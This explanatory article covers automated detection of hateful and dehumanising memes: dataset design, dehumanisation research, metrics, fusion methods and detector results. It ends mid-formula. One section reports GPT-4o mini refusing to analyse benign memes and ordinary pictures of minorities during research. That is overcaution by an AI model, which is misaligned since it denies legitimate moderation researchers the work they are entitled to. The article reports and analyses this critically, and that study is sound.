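# Detecting hateful and dehumanising memes with multimodal AI, and the difficulty of labelling them

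## What makes a meme hateful or dehumanising?

A meme is a still image with a short text, usually a joke, made to be copied, altered and shared. A hateful meme attacks people because of a protected characteristic, which is a trait covered by a hate speech rule, such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. People post far more images than human moderators could inspect, so automated systems called detectors do much of the work of judging whether a meme is hateful.

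Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) use an invented example in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* to show why hateful memes are hard to detect. A picture of a skunk is captioned "love the way you smell today". The caption is a compliment by itself and the picture is harmless, but together they make an insult. Replacing the skunk with roses would make the caption a compliment again, while changing only the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" would make the meme a remark about skunks.

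The skunk meme is mean but not hateful, because "you" could be anybody. It would become hateful if the picture or caption made clear that "you" meant a group such as Muslims or immigrants.

### Where the line runs

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory assembled 10,000 memes for training and testing detectors, and they needed a rule that annotators (the people who label the memes) could apply. Their rule counts a meme as hateful if it directly or indirectly attacks people because of race, ethnicity, caste, nationality, immigration status, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability or disease. Attacks include violent speech, dehumanising speech (comparing people with non-human things such as animals), claims that a group is inferior, and calls to exclude or segregate it. Mocking a hate crime also counts as hateful.

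A meme that attacks an individual, famous or not, does not count as hateful if the attack has nothing to do with a protected characteristic. Attacks on groups that perpetrate hate, such as terrorist organisations, are not hateful either, unless the meme equates the organisation with a whole race or ethnic group. Annotators and detectors therefore both need information about who is in the picture and what that person or group has done.

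The exception for individuals makes animal comparisons harder to judge. A meme that calls a minister a snake for breaking a promise attacks one person's conduct, so the rule allows it. A meme that calls a Black minister an ape also names only one person, but it uses an old racist comparison to attack them on the basis of race, so identifying the animal is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

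Animal comparisons are also a small part of this dataset. Kiela and colleagues sorted the hateful memes in their development set by type of attack. Researchers use this set to check a model before the final test. Comparisons with animals made up 4.0% of the hateful memes and comparisons with objects 9.2%. Comparisons with criminals (17.2%) and negative stereotypes (15.6%) were more common. The development set has about 500 memes, half of them hateful, so 4.0% is roughly ten memes. A detector could miss all ten with little effect on its overall score.

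Many other datasets do not use the label "hateful" at all. Martinez Pandiani, Tjong Kim Sang and Ceolin (2025), in *'Toxic' memes*, reviewed 158 papers and 34 datasets and found twelve overlapping labels in use. "Abusive", for instance, is a synonym for "offensive" in one paper and for "harmful" in two others. Three of the terms need separating from "hateful":

- An offensive meme is rude or insulting and aims to upset or embarrass someone. The victim need not belong to any protected group.
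- A harmful meme could hurt a person, an organisation, a community or society at large, for example by defaming someone. On the definition most often cited, every hateful or offensive meme is harmful, but plenty of harmful memes are neither.
- "Toxic" is the umbrella term that Martinez Pandiani and colleagues use for the whole field, including disinformation and propaganda.

A meme that mocks a colleague's haircut may be offensive, and one that recommends drinking bleach is harmful, but neither is hateful. A detector's score on an "offensive" dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find hate. Kiela and colleagues considered labelling memes as hateful, offensive or normal, but rejected this three-way split because the border between hateful and offensive is unclear and the resulting decision is harder to act on. As a result, a nasty meme with no protected target gets the same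 label as a harmless one.

### Two ways of denying humanity

Kiela and colleagues cover dehumanising speech in a single clause. The psychologist Nick Haslam gives a much fuller account in *Dehumanization* (2006), a review of earlier research. He argues that we must define humanness before we can say what dehumanisation takes away, and that "humanness" has two senses.

One sense of humanness covers the traits that separate people from other animals: refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought. People tend to see these traits as products of upbringing and culture. The other sense covers what is typical of people, whether or not animals share it, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. Haslam compares these traits to wings, which are central to being a bird but do not reliably distinguish birds from other creatures.

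Haslam uses the term "animalistic dehumanisation" for denying people the traits that separate humans from animals, which makes them seem coarse, childish, amoral and ruled by appetite. Those who dehumanise others this way tend to feel disgust and contempt for them and see them as inferior. Haslam finds it mainly in ethnic conflict and in the treatment of people with disabilities. Racist descriptions have compared Africans to apes, and other groups to dogs, pigs, rats, parasites or insects.

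Mechanistic dehumanisation denies people warmth, feeling and will, and portrays them as cold, passive and interchangeable, like machines or objects. It typically involves indifference, and its victims seem distant more than inferior. Haslam's main examples come from medicine and technology, but the objectification of women is closely related, and Kiela and colleagues note that their dataset contains memes equating women with dishwashers.

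The same image can dehumanise in both ways at once. Haslam gives the example of violent pornography, which treats women as objects and also degrades them. Neither form of dehumanisation needs an explicit comparison. A meme can present a group as stupid, filthy and unable to control itself without showing an animal, so a detector that looks for animals will miss it.

### Source, target and who supplies them

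A dehumanising metaphor presents people as something non-human, such as rats, apes, a disease or a flood. The non-human thing is the source of the metaphor, and the people are its target. To understand the metaphor, a reader carries features across from source to target. Rats are dirty, breed fast and spread disease, so a reader who accepts that a group "are rats" has reason to believe all of this about the group. The reader may also carry across the usual response to rats, which is to exterminate them.

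Vermin metaphors get special attention because of that last step. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, treat them as one of four measurable components of dehumanisation, alongside negative evaluation, moral disgust and the denial of agency. They note the role of these metaphors in the genocides of Jews in Nazi Germany and of Tutsis in Rwanda. They take their measurements from newspaper text, where a single sentence usually contains both the metaphor's source and its target.

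In a meme, the image can supply the source of a dehumanising comparison and the text its target. For example, a picture of a skunk can be the source and the word "you" in the caption the target. The roles can also be reversed. *Dehumanization and Perceptions of Immoral Intergroup Behavior* opens with a 2018 advertisement by the clothing company H&M that showed a young Black boy in a sweatshirt with the words "coolest monkey in the jungle". The advertisement is not a meme, but it works the same way, with the photograph supplying the target and the text the source. The slogan and the picture of a boy would each be ordinary on their own in children's clothing advertising. The racist comparison appears only when a viewer combines them and knows the history of likening Black people to apes. H&M apologised and withdrew the advertisement after a public outcry.

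MET-Meme, a dataset of about 10,000 English and Chinese memes that Martinez Pandiani and colleagues include in their survey, has separate labels for metaphors in which the text dominates, the image dominates, or the two complement each other. The skunk meme would fit best in the last group.

Memes that dehumanise use at least three devices, and they set a detector different problems.

The simplest way a meme dehumanises people is by equating them with an animal. A caption calls a group rats, or an image puts a person's photograph beside a chimpanzee's. The meme includes both the animal and the person or group, and the detector has to connect them. Simianisation, the portrayal of people as apes or monkeys, often takes this form. Polli (2025), in *A multimodal critical perspective on the challenges of automatic detection*, analysed simianising memes from Kiela's dataset and from a collection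 of memes made by ordinary users. According to Polli, interpreting them takes pragmatic and intercultural skill, as well as attention to how text and image interact.

An animal character can also stand in for a group. Imagine a cartoon of rats climbing out of a boat, with the caption "the new neighbours are here". The cartoon shows no people and names no group, so the viewer has to work out the target from the boat, the word "neighbours" and whatever is in the news that week. A detector that only describes the image will identify the rats correctly but miss that they stand for a group of people.

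The remaining device is exaggeration. A racist caricature is a drawing that enlarges or distorts features attributed to an ethnic or religious group, such as the nose or lips, in order to demean the group. The person is still drawn as a person and may not be compared to anything else. However, Haslam notes that such drawings often distort features to make ethnic others look like animals, so caricature can overlap with animal comparison. Kiela and colleagues' list of attack types has no separate entry for caricature, and "negative stereotypes" is probably the nearest.

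### Do ape comparisons change how people judge?

*Not Yet Human* (Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2008) reports six studies on the association between Black people and apes in the United States. The studies used faces, line drawings, single words and newspaper articles, not memes.

In one experiment, 121 male students at Stanford watched a screen that flashed photographs of Black faces, photographs of White faces or a meaningless pattern for 30 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. They then saw blurred drawings of animals grow clearer over 41 frames and pressed a key as soon as they recognised the animal. Students shown Black faces recognised apes after about 20 frames on average, compared with 23 for those shown no face and 26 for those shown White faces. The results were similar for White and non-White students, and did not depend on their scores on a questionnaire about racial attitudes.

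In another experiment, Goff and colleagues flashed either words for apes or words for big cats, such as lions and panthers, at 115 White male students at Pennsylvania State University. The students then watched a two-minute video of police officers beating a suspect and rated how justified the violence was on a seven-point scale. A mugshot had led them to believe the suspect was either Black or White. For the Black suspect, the average rating was 3.88 after ape words and 2.90 after big-cat words. For the White suspect, it was 2.86 and 3.13, a difference that chance could easily produce. Big cats were a sensible control because people in a preliminary test had linked them more strongly than apes with both violence and Africa.

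Goff and colleagues also analysed press coverage of 153 Philadelphia murder defendants who were eligible for the death penalty between 1979 and 1999. Articles about Black defendants contained an average of 8.5 words that readers associated with apes, compared with 2.2 for White defendants, and Black defendants sentenced to death had drawn more such words than those who were spared. The comparison controls for the severity of the crime, the amount of coverage and other factors. However, only 15 of the defendants were White, and archival data cannot show that the words influenced jurors, because reporters and jurors may have reacted to the same details of a case.

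The experiments have a different weakness because they rely on priming, in which brief exposure to one thing is supposed to influence a later judgement about another. Priming results have often failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the work. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* gathered 70 close replications of 49 findings. Only 17% produced a significant result in the original direction, and 94% found a smaller effect than the original study had. Replications did far better when one of the original authors took part. Goff's own experiments appear to have no published close replication, so their reliability is uncertain. The police video experiment averaged fewer than 30 students in each of its four conditions, so it gives at best a rough idea of the size of the effect. *The essence of innocence*, a later set of four studies that built on this work, found that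 the ape association predicted racial disparities in police violence towards children. This extends the finding to real policing but does not repeat the original experiments.

There is a separate dispute about why animal comparisons do damage. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* tested whether they make people see the target group as less than human, using written descriptions of made-up political groups, some with animal slurs and some without. The results suggested that readers instead came to see the groups as unpleasant people, but still as people. If that is right, "dehumanising" describes the content of the comparison better than its effect on readers.

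The Hateful Memes dataset counts the comparison itself as an attack, whatever its effect on viewers, so its definition does not depend on how this dispute ends.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Researchers describe a detector's performance with a few measures that can be explained with a simple example. Suppose a detector classifies 100 memes, 20 of which are hateful.

| | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged | Total |
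|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful memes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless memes | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Recall is the share of hateful memes that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged memes that are hateful, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The ten harmless memes it flagged are false positives. Flagging more memes usually raises recall and lowers precision, so either number alone is easy to improve and is a poor measure of the detector.

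F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, which here gives 0.67. If either precision or recall is close to zero, F1 is too. Some papers instead report a "macro" F1, the average of the F1 for hateful memes and the F1 for harmless ones. In this example the F1 for harmless memes is 0.90, so macro F1 is 0.78, which makes the same detector look a good deal better.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 85%. That is only five percentage points higher than the 80% a detector would get by never flagging anything.

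Most detectors give each meme a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a meme counts as hateful. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random hateful meme scores above a random harmless one. For example, 20 hateful and 80 harmless memes form 1,600 pairs, and if the hateful meme scores higher in 1,360 of them, AUROC is 0.85. A detector that guesses gets 0.5. Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main measure for their dataset. They also report accuracy, which is not misleading there because half of the test memes are hateful.

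## Why must a detector read image and text together?

Most early research on detecting hate speech used only text, mainly from Twitter (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, *Memes in the Wild*, 2021). The easiest way to apply that research to memes would be to run a text detector on the extracted caption and ignore the picture. Shortcuts like this have worked surprisingly well on other tasks that combine pictures and language. Kiela and colleagues give the example of visual question answering, where simple systems scored well at answering questions about photographs without any sophisticated understanding of how the photograph and the question fit together. They designed the Hateful Memes dataset so that a detector using only the caption or only the picture would fail.

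### Rebuilding memes on stock photographs

Facebook started with more than 1 million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators then kept only memes with English text and removed any that contained slurs or broke other rules, for example by showing nudity or calling for violence, which left about 46,000 candidates.

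Facebook did not know who had made these memes, so it could not get clear permission to publish the pictures. Instead, annotators rebuilt each meme with a photograph from Getty Images' stock library that kept the meme's meaning when combined with the same words. If they found no such photograph, they discarded the meme. If they found one, they used a purpose-built tool to put the original text on it. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020) gives the example of a meme with a photograph of a desert, which they would replace with a photograph of a similar desert.

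A different group of annotators rated the rebuilt memes for hatefulness. When a meme was hateful, annotators tried to make harmless versions by changing the picture or the words. After a final quality check, the dataset contained exactly 10,000 memes. Annotators worked for an average of 27 minutes on each meme, or about 4,500 hours in total.

### Changing half of a meme

The harmless versions are called benign confounders. Each one differs from a hateful meme only in its picture or only in its text, and only as much as needed to make it harmless. Besides the skunk meme, Kiela and colleagues invented one that implies nobody loves the reader, by putting the caption "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed in an empty desert.

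An image confounder keeps the caption but replaces the desert with a crowd of people, which makes the caption kind. A detector that processes only the text must give both memes the same verdict, because their words are identical. It therefore gets exactly one of the two right, however well it understands English. It either flags the kind meme by mistake or misses the mean one.

A text confounder keeps the desert but changes the caption to "look how many people hate you". The desert now implies that nobody does, so the meme is reassuring. A text-only detector could classify this pair correctly because the captions differ, although the word "hate" may well lead it to flag the wrong one. An image-only detector must misclassify one of them because both use the same picture. No detector limited to the text or to the picture can classify the original and both of its confounders correctly.

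The confounders also make individual words less useful as clues. "Dishwasher", which some memes in the dataset use to demean women, is one of the most common words in the hateful memes that depend on both image and text. It is at least as common in the image confounders, so a detector that learned to flag the word would flag many harmless memes too.

Kiela and colleagues set aside 1,000 memes as a test set, with this composition:

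| Type of meme | Share of test set |
|---|---:|
| Hateful only when picture and text combine | 40% |
| Hateful in the text or the picture alone | 10% |
| Harmless, with the text of a hateful meme and a new picture | 20% |
| Harmless, with the picture of a hateful meme and new text | 20% |
| Harmless, chosen at random | 10% |

This composition limits the accuracy of a text-only detector. If each of the 200 image confounders appears in the test set with its hateful original, the detector must get one meme in each pair wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80%. In practice it should do worse, because the other hateful memes in the largest group also have captions that look harmless.

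The builders wanted a hard test, so four out of five hateful test memes need both picture and text. The proportion is not an estimate of how many hateful memes on Facebook work this way. When a meme was hateful without the combination, the hate was almost always in the text.

### Late and early fusion

A detector that receives both the picture and the caption may still fail to connect them, depending on when it combines the two.

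In late fusion, one model scores the caption, another scores the picture, and the system averages the two scores. Suppose a meme puts the caption "look how many people love you" over a picture of an empty desert. The text model gives the caption a score of 0.1 because it reads as a compliment, and the image model gives the picture 0.1 because deserts are harmless. The average is also 0.1, so the system misses the insult.

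Better scores for the separate parts would not fully solve this problem. Consider all four combinations of the two pictures and two captions:

| Picture | Caption | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | "look how many people love you" | Mean |
| Crowd | "look how many people love you" | Kind |
| Empty desert | "look how many people hate you" | Kind |
| Crowd | "look how many people hate you" | Mean |

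The two mean memes use each picture once and each caption once, and so do the two kind memes. A late-fusion system that averages a picture score and a caption score therefore gives both pairs the same total, whatever the individual scores are, so it cannot rank both mean memes above both kind ones. The dataset does not systematically include the combination in the last row, because confounders are always harmless, so late fusion could in principle do better on this dataset than on all four combinations.

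A middle option is for each model to produce an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or text so that similar items get similar numbers. The system joins the two embeddings end to end and passes them to a small network, which produces one score. This network can learn some combinations of image and text, but it receives only a summary of the whole picture and one of the whole caption.

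Early fusion combines the picture and text before either has been reduced to a summary. Visual BERT, one of the models that Kiela and colleagues tested, works roughly as follows:

1. An object detector finds regions of the picture, such as a person or a chair, and represents each one as an embedding.
2. The system splits the caption into words or parts of words and gives each an embedding too.
3. A single model processes all of these embeddings together in 12 layers. In each layer, the embedding of a word can change in response to the regions of the picture, and the other way round.
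4. After the last layer, the system calculates a score for the meme as a whole.

The embedding for "love" can therefore differ depending on whether the image shows an empty desert or a crowd. The model still has to learn from examples that this difference matters. Facebook AI describes late fusion as easier to build but less effective for memes like these.

A more recent experiment shows how much the method of combining image and text can matter. *GatedCLIP* (2026) compares two detectors that use the same unmodified embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Averaging the image and text embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.49 on the Hateful Memes validation set, no better than guessing, while a trained fusion network reached 0.66. The higher score is still weak, below the best of the original 2020 models, so the comparison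 is useful only as evidence about fusion.

### The results in 2020

Kiela and colleagues fine-tuned eleven existing models, training them further on the dataset's examples. The table shows some of their test results, averaged over three training runs. BERT is a language model from Google, and ResNet-152 is an image-recognition network.

| Detector | How it uses picture and text | Accuracy | AUROC |
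|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-152 | Picture only | 52.7% | 0.54 |
| BERT | Text only | 62.8% | 0.69 |
| BERT and ResNet-152, averaged | Late fusion | 63.2% | 0.69 |
| BERT and ResNet-152, joined | Middle fusion | 61.5% | 0.68 |
| Visual BERT, also pretrained on captioned photographs | Early fusion | 69.5% | 0.75 |
| Trained annotators | Both | 84.7% | – |

Adding the picture by late fusion improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. Middle fusion did slightly worse than BERT alone. Only early fusion clearly improved accuracy, and not in every model. An early-fusion model that used a coarse representation of the whole picture, without separate regions, scored 62.8%, the same as BERT.

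The best model was still 15 percentage points less accurate than people. To measure human accuracy, new annotators labelled the test memes in ten batches and were between 83% and 87% accurate on each. They were trained in the hate speech definition but were not experts. An earlier version of the paper gave the best model's accuracy as 64.7%, and some accounts of the dataset still use that lower figure.

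Facebook then offered $100,000 in prizes for better detectors. More than 3,300 people took part, and the organisers evaluated their entries on a new, unseen test set. According to DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, the host's page about the competition, the top five entries had AUROC scores of 0.79 to 0.84 and accuracies of 70% to 75%. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020) lists Ron Zhu first, with an AUROC of 0.845. This score is not comparable with the human result of 84.7%, which is an accuracy. The best entries' accuracy was still about ten points below the annotators', although the annotators had labelled the earlier test set.

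The five winning teams combined several vision and language models, and some added hand-written rules or labels from object-detection software, but these methods required no new idea about how memes work.

Xiayu Zhong's *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020) reports a much higher score on the competition's test set, with an AUROC of 0.923 and an accuracy of 86.8%. Zhong calls it the winning solution in the subtitle, but it is not among Facebook AI's five winners. Zhong used rules to infer the labels of some test memes with near certainty, then added those memes to the training data. Kirk and colleagues describe this as exploiting a statistical bias in how Facebook generated the dataset. Confounders make such tricks possible because anyone who finds two test memes with the same caption can guess that one is hateful and the other is its harmless version. Users do not post memes in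 matched pairs on a real platform, so Zhong's score is poor evidence of how well the system would detect hate on one.

### What the rebuilt memes leave out

Kiela and colleagues rebuilt memes with stock photographs partly for licensing reasons, but also to record every caption exactly and reduce visual bias. Annotators entered the captions in the rebuilding tool, so detectors do not depend on error-prone software to extract text from pictures. Without rebuilding, a detector could score well by recognising where a meme came from, if hateful memes tended to come from a particular meme-making tool or image source.

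Some linguists object that the rebuilt memes differ from those people share. In *Criticità dei modelli computazionali nell'interpretazione testo-immagine nei meme d'odio*, a lecture on the limits of computational models, Sindoni (2024) calls the rebuilt memes "in vitro" and compares them with memes by ordinary users in English, Italian, Spanish and German. Sindoni argues that a meme's meaning also depends on its context, culture and the languages its viewers know. Polli makes a similar comparison for memes that portray people as apes.

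A stock photograph can lose the meaning that a familiar meme template carries. *What Makes a Meme a Meme?* (Hazman, McKeever and Griffith, 2024) describes two such templates, "Socially Awkward Penguin" and "Socially Awesome Penguin", which look nearly the same. Viewers can tell whether the joke is about embarrassment or charm only from the direction the penguin faces and the colour of the background. Those meanings come from millions of earlier memes, and another photograph of a penguin would not have them.

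Facebook's annotators were supposed to discard memes that lost their meaning when the picture was replaced. The dataset therefore probably has too few memes that rely on a well-known template. It probably also has too few racist caricatures, because a commercial photo library is unlikely to contain substitutes for them. Such gaps also have causes other than replacing pictures. Hazman and colleagues examined random samples from seven leading meme datasets and found no sign of reused meme material in 50.4% of the items.

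Kiela and colleagues also removed memes with slurs on the grounds that a slur is hateful without the picture, which ignores slurs that their targets have reclaimed. The filter missed some, and slurs were still the main form of attack in 2.0% of the hateful memes in the development set. All the memes in the dataset are in English, and the source material came only from groups in the United States.

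Hateful memes are also a small minority of what people post, so a detector's precision on this evenly balanced test would overstate its precision on a platform. In its announcement, Facebook AI claims that the dataset's mix of attacks and targets reflects the original examples. Kiela and colleagues more cautiously describe the sample as "not necessarily representative", which is easier to defend after so many rounds of selection.

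### Trying the detectors on other memes

Researchers have tested the objection by training detectors on Facebook's memes and running them on memes from elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest, an image-sharing site, and labelled them by search term, counting results for "sexist" memes as hateful, for example, and results for "wholesome" memes as harmless. They compared detectors on a sample of these and on 540 Facebook memes, and 37% of each set was hateful. For the Facebook memes, they tried both the exact captions and captions that software extracted from the images.

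| Detector | F1, Facebook, exact captions | F1, Facebook, extracted captions | F1, Pinterest, extracted captions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, text only | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Late fusion | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| CLIP with a classifier trained on Facebook memes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

BERT's entire drop in performance came from errors in extracting the text. Those errors lowered late fusion's performance a little, and the change to Pinterest memes lowered it much more. The Pinterest memes were also more varied. About 15% consisted only of text, and 7% were screenshots, such as pictures of a conversation.

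The classifier built on CLIP did not get worse on Pinterest memes. It received no separate caption, but CLIP can read some of the text in a picture. Kirk and colleagues plausibly attribute its stability to CLIP's huge and varied training data. However, its F1 score was low on both sets, barely above the 0.54 that a detector would get by flagging every meme when 37% are hateful.

The Pinterest labels are also rough. The researchers checked 50 memes labelled hateful and found that 10 were not. Pinterest blocks searches for "racist" memes and racial slurs, so the test covers mostly sexist and generally offensive material and gives little information about racist comparisons with animals.

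Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues, in *Feels Bad Man*, found a more severe failure on memes from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, an anonymous forum known for far-right content. They trained UNITER, an early-fusion model, on Facebook's dataset with the settings of Niklas Muennighoff, who came second in the competition, and tested it on 750 hateful and 1,001 harmless memes from the board. Its AUROC was 0.56, close to chance, and it missed about three in four of the hateful memes (recall 0.24). Errors in extracting the captions cannot explain the result, because the researchers corrected them by hand.

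When Jennifer and colleagues trained UNITER on other memes from the same 4chan board, its AUROC rose to 0.99, so the memes were not too difficult for this kind of model. Some of that improvement may come from characters and images that recur on the board, and the researchers defined hate somewhat differently from Facebook. But the gap is far too large to be explained by the difference in definitions. Most likely, the model had not learned from Facebook's rebuilt memes what hateful memes on 4chan look like.

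Their collection also includes 2,778 hateful images with no text, compared with 3,442 that have text. Facebook's dataset contains almost no hateful images without text. A detector for a real platform has to connect a picture with its caption and also recognise hateful pictures that have no caption.

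## How do current detectors reach a verdict, and how accurate are they?

Most current detectors adapt a large model that already handles images and language well to memes. Some use a small classifier trained on the model's embeddings. Others compare a new meme with memes that people have already labelled. The rest use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and outputs a verdict as text.

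### Classifiers on CLIP embeddings

The simplest of these designs is a form of middle fusion. CLIP turns a meme's picture and caption into embeddings, and a small network combines them into a score between 0 and 1, with no explanation. Researchers train the network on memes labelled hateful or harmless, adjusting it after each batch so that its scores move towards the labels. They often adjust parts of CLIP too.

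CLIP learned to match pictures with captions that describe them, but the caption of a hateful meme rarely describes its picture. Much of the research has therefore gone into better ways of combining the two embeddings. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these systems on Hateful Memes and MAMI, a dataset of 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes from social media and other websites, labelled for misogyny.

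An ordinary fine-tuned CLIP classifier was 72.0% accurate on Hateful Memes and 68.4% on MAMI. HateCLIPper, which models interactions between individual features of the image and text embeddings, reached 76.1% and 74.8%. RGCL reached 78.8% and 78.4% by also training the embeddings so that similar-looking memes with different labels end up further apart. On Hateful Memes, it was level with two vision-language models of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) fine-tuned in the usual way.

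### Looking up similar memes

RA-HMD, the system that Mei and colleagues propose, applies RGCL's idea to a vision-language model. The best version uses Qwen2-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and works as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune the model to answer "hateful" or "benign" when it receives a meme. At the same time, they train a small classifier on the model's internal representation of the meme.
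2. They freeze the large model and train only the small networks on top of it. For each training meme, the system finds a similar meme with the same label and a similar one with the opposite label. Training pulls the first closer and pushes the second away.
3. Given a new meme, the system can either use the classifier's score or find the most similar labelled memes and let them vote.

The second step minimises this quantity, where s₊ is the similarity to the meme with the same label and s₋ the similarity to the meme with the opposite label:

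loss = −log( e^s₊ / (e^s₊ + e^s₋) )

If a hateful meme has a similarity of 0.6 to another hateful meme and 0.8 to its benign confounder, which has the same caption, the loss is 0.80. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. Training therefore focuses most on pairs that look alike but mean different things.

In the vote, each hateful neighbour adds its similarity to a total and each harmless neighbour subtracts its own. If the total is positive, the detector labels the new meme hateful. For example, if the three nearest neighbours are two hateful memes with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 and a harmless one with 0.8, the total is 0.7 and the label is "hateful". Accuracy stopped improving at around 20 neighbours.

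RA-HMD's best result on Hateful Memes, 82.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.91, came from its classifier. The vote among neighbouring labelled memes was 81.8% accurate, so it gained nothing on memes like those in the training data. But the vote lets a moderator see which memes decided the verdict, and a platform can add new examples without retraining the model.

### Asking a general-purpose model

A zero-shot detector needs no labelled memes. A vision-language model answers a question about the meme it is shown. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, asked Qwen2.5-VL "Is it hateful?" and told it to answer yes or no. The 7-billion-parameter version correctly classified 63.4% of the Hateful Memes test set and 56.3% of the MAMI test set.

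Half the memes in each test set are hateful, so random guessing would score 50%. On MAMI, the model's macro F1 was only 47.3%, which means it gave the same answer to the great majority of memes. The prompt was also slightly mismatched to MAMI, because it was about hate and the dataset's annotators had labelled misogyny.

Larger commercial models do better, but by less than their general abilities might suggest. Mei and colleagues measured 65.0% accuracy on Hateful Memes for OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.3% for GPT-4.1, on a larger test set with a smaller share of hateful memes. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 71.7% for GPT-5.5. An ordinary fine-tuned CLIP classifier, a far smaller model,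 does about as well. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5, so the best zero-shot score in late 2026 may be higher.

One higher zero-shot figure looks like an error. Kmainasi and colleagues report 77.0% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.58 for Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta. Their test set has 750 hateful and 1,250 harmless memes, so 77% accuracy would mean a macro F1 of at least 0.70.

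Changing the prompt has unpredictable effects. Kmainasi and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step before answering raised macro F1 on Hateful Memes by about two points on average, and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 74.1%. Saha and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made six of their seven models worse, including GPT-5.5, which fell to 67.1%. In Mei and colleagues' test, putting four labelled examples in the prompt raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy only from 63.2% to 63.8%.

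Saha and colleagues also used the benign confounders for a stricter test. They took 1,050 pairs of memes with the same caption and different pictures, one hateful and one harmless, and counted how often a model classified both correctly. The best combination of model and prompt got both right in 25% of pairs, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each meme. The models usually gave both memes in a pair the same verdict, as a detector that ignored the picture would.

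### When the model refuses to answer

Commercial models sometimes refuse to discuss a meme. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, sent 500 memes from the public training split of Hateful Memes to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was then the default in the free version of ChatGPT. Of the 487 usable responses, 144 were refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."

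The researchers then resent the picture from each refused meme without its caption, with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 of the pictures and described the other 72. Selvanayagam and Kurti conclude that GPT-4o mini has separate safety filters for images and text, which block a meme before the model can consider its picture and caption together.

The refusals are real, but the evidence for two filters is weaker. The researchers attributed 72 refusals to the text only because the picture alone had passed. They did not send the captions alone, so some of these refusals may have been caused by the combination of picture and text, which a good detector should notice. The second request was also worded differently from the first, which had asked the model to identify hateful memes. And a refusal in ordinary words could come from the model itself rather than a separate filter.

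The refused pictures included a photograph of Adolf Hitler, but also pictures of a Pride parade and a group of Ethiopian Jews, and a popular picture of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio. A detector that cannot process ordinary pictures of minorities will fail most often on memes about the people it is supposed to protect.

Refusals also distort the accuracy figures. Selvanayagam and Kurti counted every refusal as a verdict of "hateful". Their results table is headed "Excluding Refusals", but its cells add up to all 487 memes, so it seems to include them. In that table, the model flags 217 memes, of which 113 are hateful, giving a precision of 52% and a recall of 90%. If the refusals are included, they make up two thirds of the flagged memes, and the high recall is weak evidence of the model's judgement.

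GPT-4o mini is an old model and this was a small sample, but other researchers have met the same problem. When the developers of ExPO-HM, a detector described below, tried OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, the company's server blocked more than 30% of their requests. They and Xu and colleagues therefore left OpenAI's models out of their comparisons. A platform using such a model would need a rule for refusals, and sending the refused memes to a human moderator would be safer than treating a refusal as a verdict.

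### Explaining before deciding

A vision-language model can also learn the task from labelled memes, most obviously by being fine-tuned to answer yes or no. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *ExPO-HM* that moderators also need to know what kind of attack a meme contains and why the system considers it harmful. They point out that human moderators start by studying a policy manual, and that nobody trains them by showing them thousands of memes marked yes or no.

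ExPO-HM follows that example. It receives a meme and a prompt to write an explanation and then a verdict. Its training has two phases.

In the first phase, the prompt contains a short policy manual that defines the types of attack. Dehumanising, for example, means "presenting a group as subhuman, explicitly or implicitly". The model learns to name the correct type of attack, or to answer "benign", and does the same for the protected characteristic under attack. Facebook published these more detailed labels for the Hateful Memes dataset in 2021.

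The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. It writes several explanations and verdicts for the same meme, and training makes it more likely to produce those that earn more than the group's average reward. For the first half of this phase, the model has to identify only the type of attack or the target. After that, half of the questions are yes-or-no questions about whether the meme is hateful. The order matters because yes-or-no questions are a poor test of an explanation, since a model can answer them correctly half the time even when its explanation is nonsense.

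ExPO-HM also rewards the model for being confident when it is right. Once the model has written its explanation, the system calculates the entropy of the verdict:

H = −Σ p log p

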